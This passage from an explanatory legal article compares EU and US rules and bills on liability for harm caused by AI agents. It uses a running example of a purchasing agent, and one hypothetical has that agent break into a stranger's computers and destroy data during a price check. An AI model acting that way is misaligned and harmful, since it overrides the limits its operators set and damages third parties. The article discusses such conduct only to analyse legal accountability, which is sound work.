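### Defective software in the European Union

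Under the European Union's product liability directive, Directive 2024/2853, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took every care. The Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a court can consider how the product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A manufacturer is also liable for defects that arise later through updates under its control.

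The Directive replaces one from 1985, which let each country cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical defective items at no less than 70 million ecus (the euro's predecessor). The new Directive drops this option, and neither a contract nor national law may limit what the manufacturer owes the injured person. EU law has therefore abandoned the kind of cap that supporters of a digital peculium want to introduce.

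It also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The Directive limits who can claim and for what. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. The Directive excludes property used exclusively for business, data used for professional purposes, and purely financial losses. If the stranger is a homeowner and the agent's mistake led to a fire in her house, she can claim all 200,000 euros. A company with a burned warehouse gets nothing under the Directive, and neither does the supplier with an unpaid bill. PocketOS would have had no claim under it for its deleted business records.

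A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Developers of AI agents will probably rely on this defence, because models often behave in ways that nobody predicted. Member states can exclude the defence under certain conditions, so the result may vary between countries.

The firm might also be a manufacturer. The Directive's definition includes a business that develops a product for its own use, which could describe a firm that built its purchasing agent on another company's model. If the defect was in the model, that company would then be liable as the maker of a component.

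In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it foresaw no agreement on the proposal, and withdrew it later that year. The company with the burned warehouse therefore has to rely on national fault law, without the proposed rules on disclosure and presumption.

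### American courts and the AI LEAD Act

American courts have not settled whether AI is a product. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes Megan Garcia's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI and Google. Her 14-year-old son died by suicide after forming an intense emotional bond with a Character.AI chatbot. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the judge accepted that the app could count as a product because the claims concerned its design, not the ideas it expressed. That ruling only let the case go forward. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that judges and state legislators lack the tools to make AI liability consistent or fair.

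In 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, a federal bill that would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken express promises about a system. Developers would also be strictly liable for a system that is defective and unreasonably dangerous. The bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not argue that nobody had designed the agent to do what it did. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, which EU product law leaves out.

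A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. But if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would be liable in its place and could then try to recover the money from the developer. The stranger could use this rule against the firm if the model came from a foreign company that no American court could reach, but the firm has only 50,000 euros to pay with.

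The supplier might not be able to sue under the bill. The headings mention harm to a "business or consumer", and the definition of a claimant includes companies, but the section that creates the right to sue mentions only individuals and attorneys general.

### Caps in the small print

Developers already cap much of their liability by contract. Anysphere's terms, for example, set a 300-dollar limit for a customer who pays 50 dollars a month. That limit does not bind a stranger harmed by the agent, but it affects who ultimately bears the loss. Suppose a flaw in the model caused the damage and the stranger recovers 200,000 euros from the deployer. Under terms like Anysphere's, the deployer could get only 300 dollars back from the developer, although the developer is the one that could fix the flaw.

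In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, objects that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can do little to test or repair a model.

The AI LEAD Act would bar developers from putting language in a contract with a deployer that waives any right, rules out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably limits liability" for harm the system causes. The same ban would apply to the terms and conditions that developers and deployers set for users. Such language would be unenforceable, according to Durbin and Hawley's section-by-section summary.

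Much would depend on the meaning of "unreasonably". A 300-dollar limit on a 200,000-euro loss would be hard to defend, but a limit of several million negotiated between two large companies would be much easier. The argument against a stricter ban is that developers would charge everyone more, including careful customers who would rather bear the risk themselves and pay less. This argument is fair for voluntary creditors, and the bill's wording allows for it.

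### Strict liability for developers

The Future of Life Institute's proposal goes further than product liability because it would not require proof of a defect. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), published in July as a model for state legislatures, would declare the development and release of frontier AI models an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting or storing explosives. A developer would be liable for all catastrophic harm its model caused, even if the developer had been careful.

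The best argument for strict liability is that victims would not have to reconstruct a developer's choices from outside to prove negligence. The cause of the harm may lie in the design, the training data or a decision about safety tests, and the developer keeps the records of all three. Strict liability also makes developers pay for the harm that remains after they have taken reasonable care. In *'Strict liability'*, Deven Desai of the Georgia Institute of Technology makes the broader case that the rule would shift risk from the public to the companies seeking fortunes from AI.

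The model bill covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run and control a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm. Every such developer that contributed to the model would be liable for the full amount and could then claim a share from the others. A developer that published the model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years, even if they came from someone else's modified version. Deployers would be exempt from this liability but could still face negligence and other existing claims.

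The bill would also rule out some of the older legal devices, because an AI model could not own property, make contracts or be a party to a lawsuit. A state that adopted it could not treat the purchasing agent as an electronic person, or let the stranger sue the agent itself as claimants sue a ship. A fund that legally belonged to the firm would still be possible.

The purchasing agent's victims would rarely benefit, because the threshold for catastrophic harm is high. It requires at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage in twelve months. One accident costing 200,000 euros falls far below this. However, the bill adds up a year's damage, so a victim's rights would depend on how many other people the model had harmed. If a euro is taken as a dollar, more than 5,000 such accidents from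 the same model in one year would pass the limit, and each victim of property damage could then sue the developer without proving fault.

The threshold also creates a sudden jump in liability. Under the bill, a developer owes nothing for $999 million of property damage but is strictly liable for the whole amount if the damage reaches $1.001 billion. A lower threshold, or none, would avoid this but would bring in many more ordinary disputes.

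Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which might help the stranger more. Targeted News Service carried her announcement on 7 October 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Trahan released the text as a discussion draft, which invites comment before anyone introduces a bill.

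In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says courts are unlikely to impose this kind of strict liability without a new statute. The report also quotes Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued several AI companies and who thinks existing consumer protection and product liability law can address much of the problem. His view is credible for a consumer with a defective chatbot, but less so for a harmed stranger, who bought nothing and may be unable to identify a defect.

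The main objection to strict liability for developers is that they would pay for deployers' carelessness, such as PocketOS's stray token. The model bill partly addresses this by preserving negligence claims against deployers, whereas Trout's plan would make only developers liable. But a victim who can collect from a rich developer without proving fault has little reason to pursue a careless deployer, and the bill lets the developer seek contribution only from other developers.

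Another Senate bill, the RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would instead give developers immunity, in effect a liability cap of zero, for errors their AI products make when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use them to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would first have to publish information about the product's limits and known failures, and it would lose the immunity if it had been reckless. The professional would be left responsible to the client, but the supplier and the stranger are not clients.

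### Harm for which nobody is liable

In autumn 2026 the Trump administration said it preferred lawsuits to new safety rules. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress in September that safety was best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, also argued that existing liability law would work better than regulation. On 9 October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It did not say what would happen if they failed to do so, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

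Relying on lawsuits works only if someone is liable under the law the court applies. Eastland found few precedents on who pays for damage caused by rogue agents or how careful developers have to be. Gabriel Weil, who proposed the punitive damages for near-catastrophes, warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

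To illustrate his warning, suppose the purchasing agent gets stuck on a price check, breaks into the stranger's computers to find the answer and destroys 200,000 euros' worth of data. Suppose also that the firm had monitored the agent properly and the developer had tested it with all reasonable care. A human buyer who did this deliberately would be a criminal. But the main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, and neither company intended the break-in. A negligence claim fails because neither was careless. AB 316 makes no difference because neither company needs the defence it bans. The stranger's best remaining hope is to persuade a court that the agent was a defective product.

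Criminal law has the same gap. American law can hold a company responsible for an employee's crime, but only if a human being had a guilty mind (Tech Policy Press, *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*). *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that existing law may have no clear answer.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act after a Senate hearing on rogue AI. Hawley's support for new AI regulation put him at odds with the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). That article, published on the morning of 1 October 2026, called the bill "upcoming". *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported later that day that the two senators had introduced it.

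The bill would amend the hacking law to impose both criminal and civil liability. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes separate tests for operators and developers. An operator, roughly the deployer, would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack.

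Under these tests, a company that ignored warnings would be liable, but both careful companies in the example would not. The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not help a stranger whom the agent harmed in some other way. Trahan's draft comes much closer to closing Weil's gap, because the developer's care would not be a defence. It is also closer than current law to Bessent's principle that creators should be liable for what they build.

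Two other drafts rely on a duty of care, so they would leave the gap open whenever a company had been careful. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a text that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, the text could override AB 316.

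None of these federal proposals is law. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

### What the supplier and the stranger would recover

The table shows how the main rules apply to the stranger's claim, assuming that the relevant court has jurisdiction and that each proposal becomes law in its current form.

| Rule | What the stranger must show | Who owes the 200,000 euros |
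|---|---|---|
| Employer's liability, using Ayres and Balkin's standard | The agent did worse than a reasonable human buyer | The firm |
| Negligence | Someone was careless, and care would probably have prevented the damage | The firm, the developer or both |
| EU product liability | A defect, and private loss of a kind the Directive covers | The developer, and perhaps the firm |
| AI LEAD Act | For example, a careless design or a dangerous defect | Usually the developer |
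| CLAIM Act draft | Harm by the agent, even if the developer was careful | The developer |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | The damage was part of a catastrophe | The developer |

Who owes the money also matters to the supplier. If the firm is liable to both victims, its 50,000 euros must cover claims of 230,000. If the money is split in proportion to their claims, the supplier gets about 6,500 euros and the stranger about 43,500. Each gets five times what a capped fund of 10,000 euros would pay them, but they still bear most of the loss.

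If the developer is liable to the stranger and can pay, the stranger recovers all 200,000 euros. The supplier then faces no competing claim on the firm's assets and recovers the full 30,000.

A clause in the developer's contract could undo the supplier's gain. If the firm had agreed to indemnify the developer for whatever it had to pay victims, the developer would claim 200,000 euros from the firm and compete with the supplier for the same 50,000. The supplier would again get about 6,500 euros. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would void such clauses, but only for catastrophic harm.
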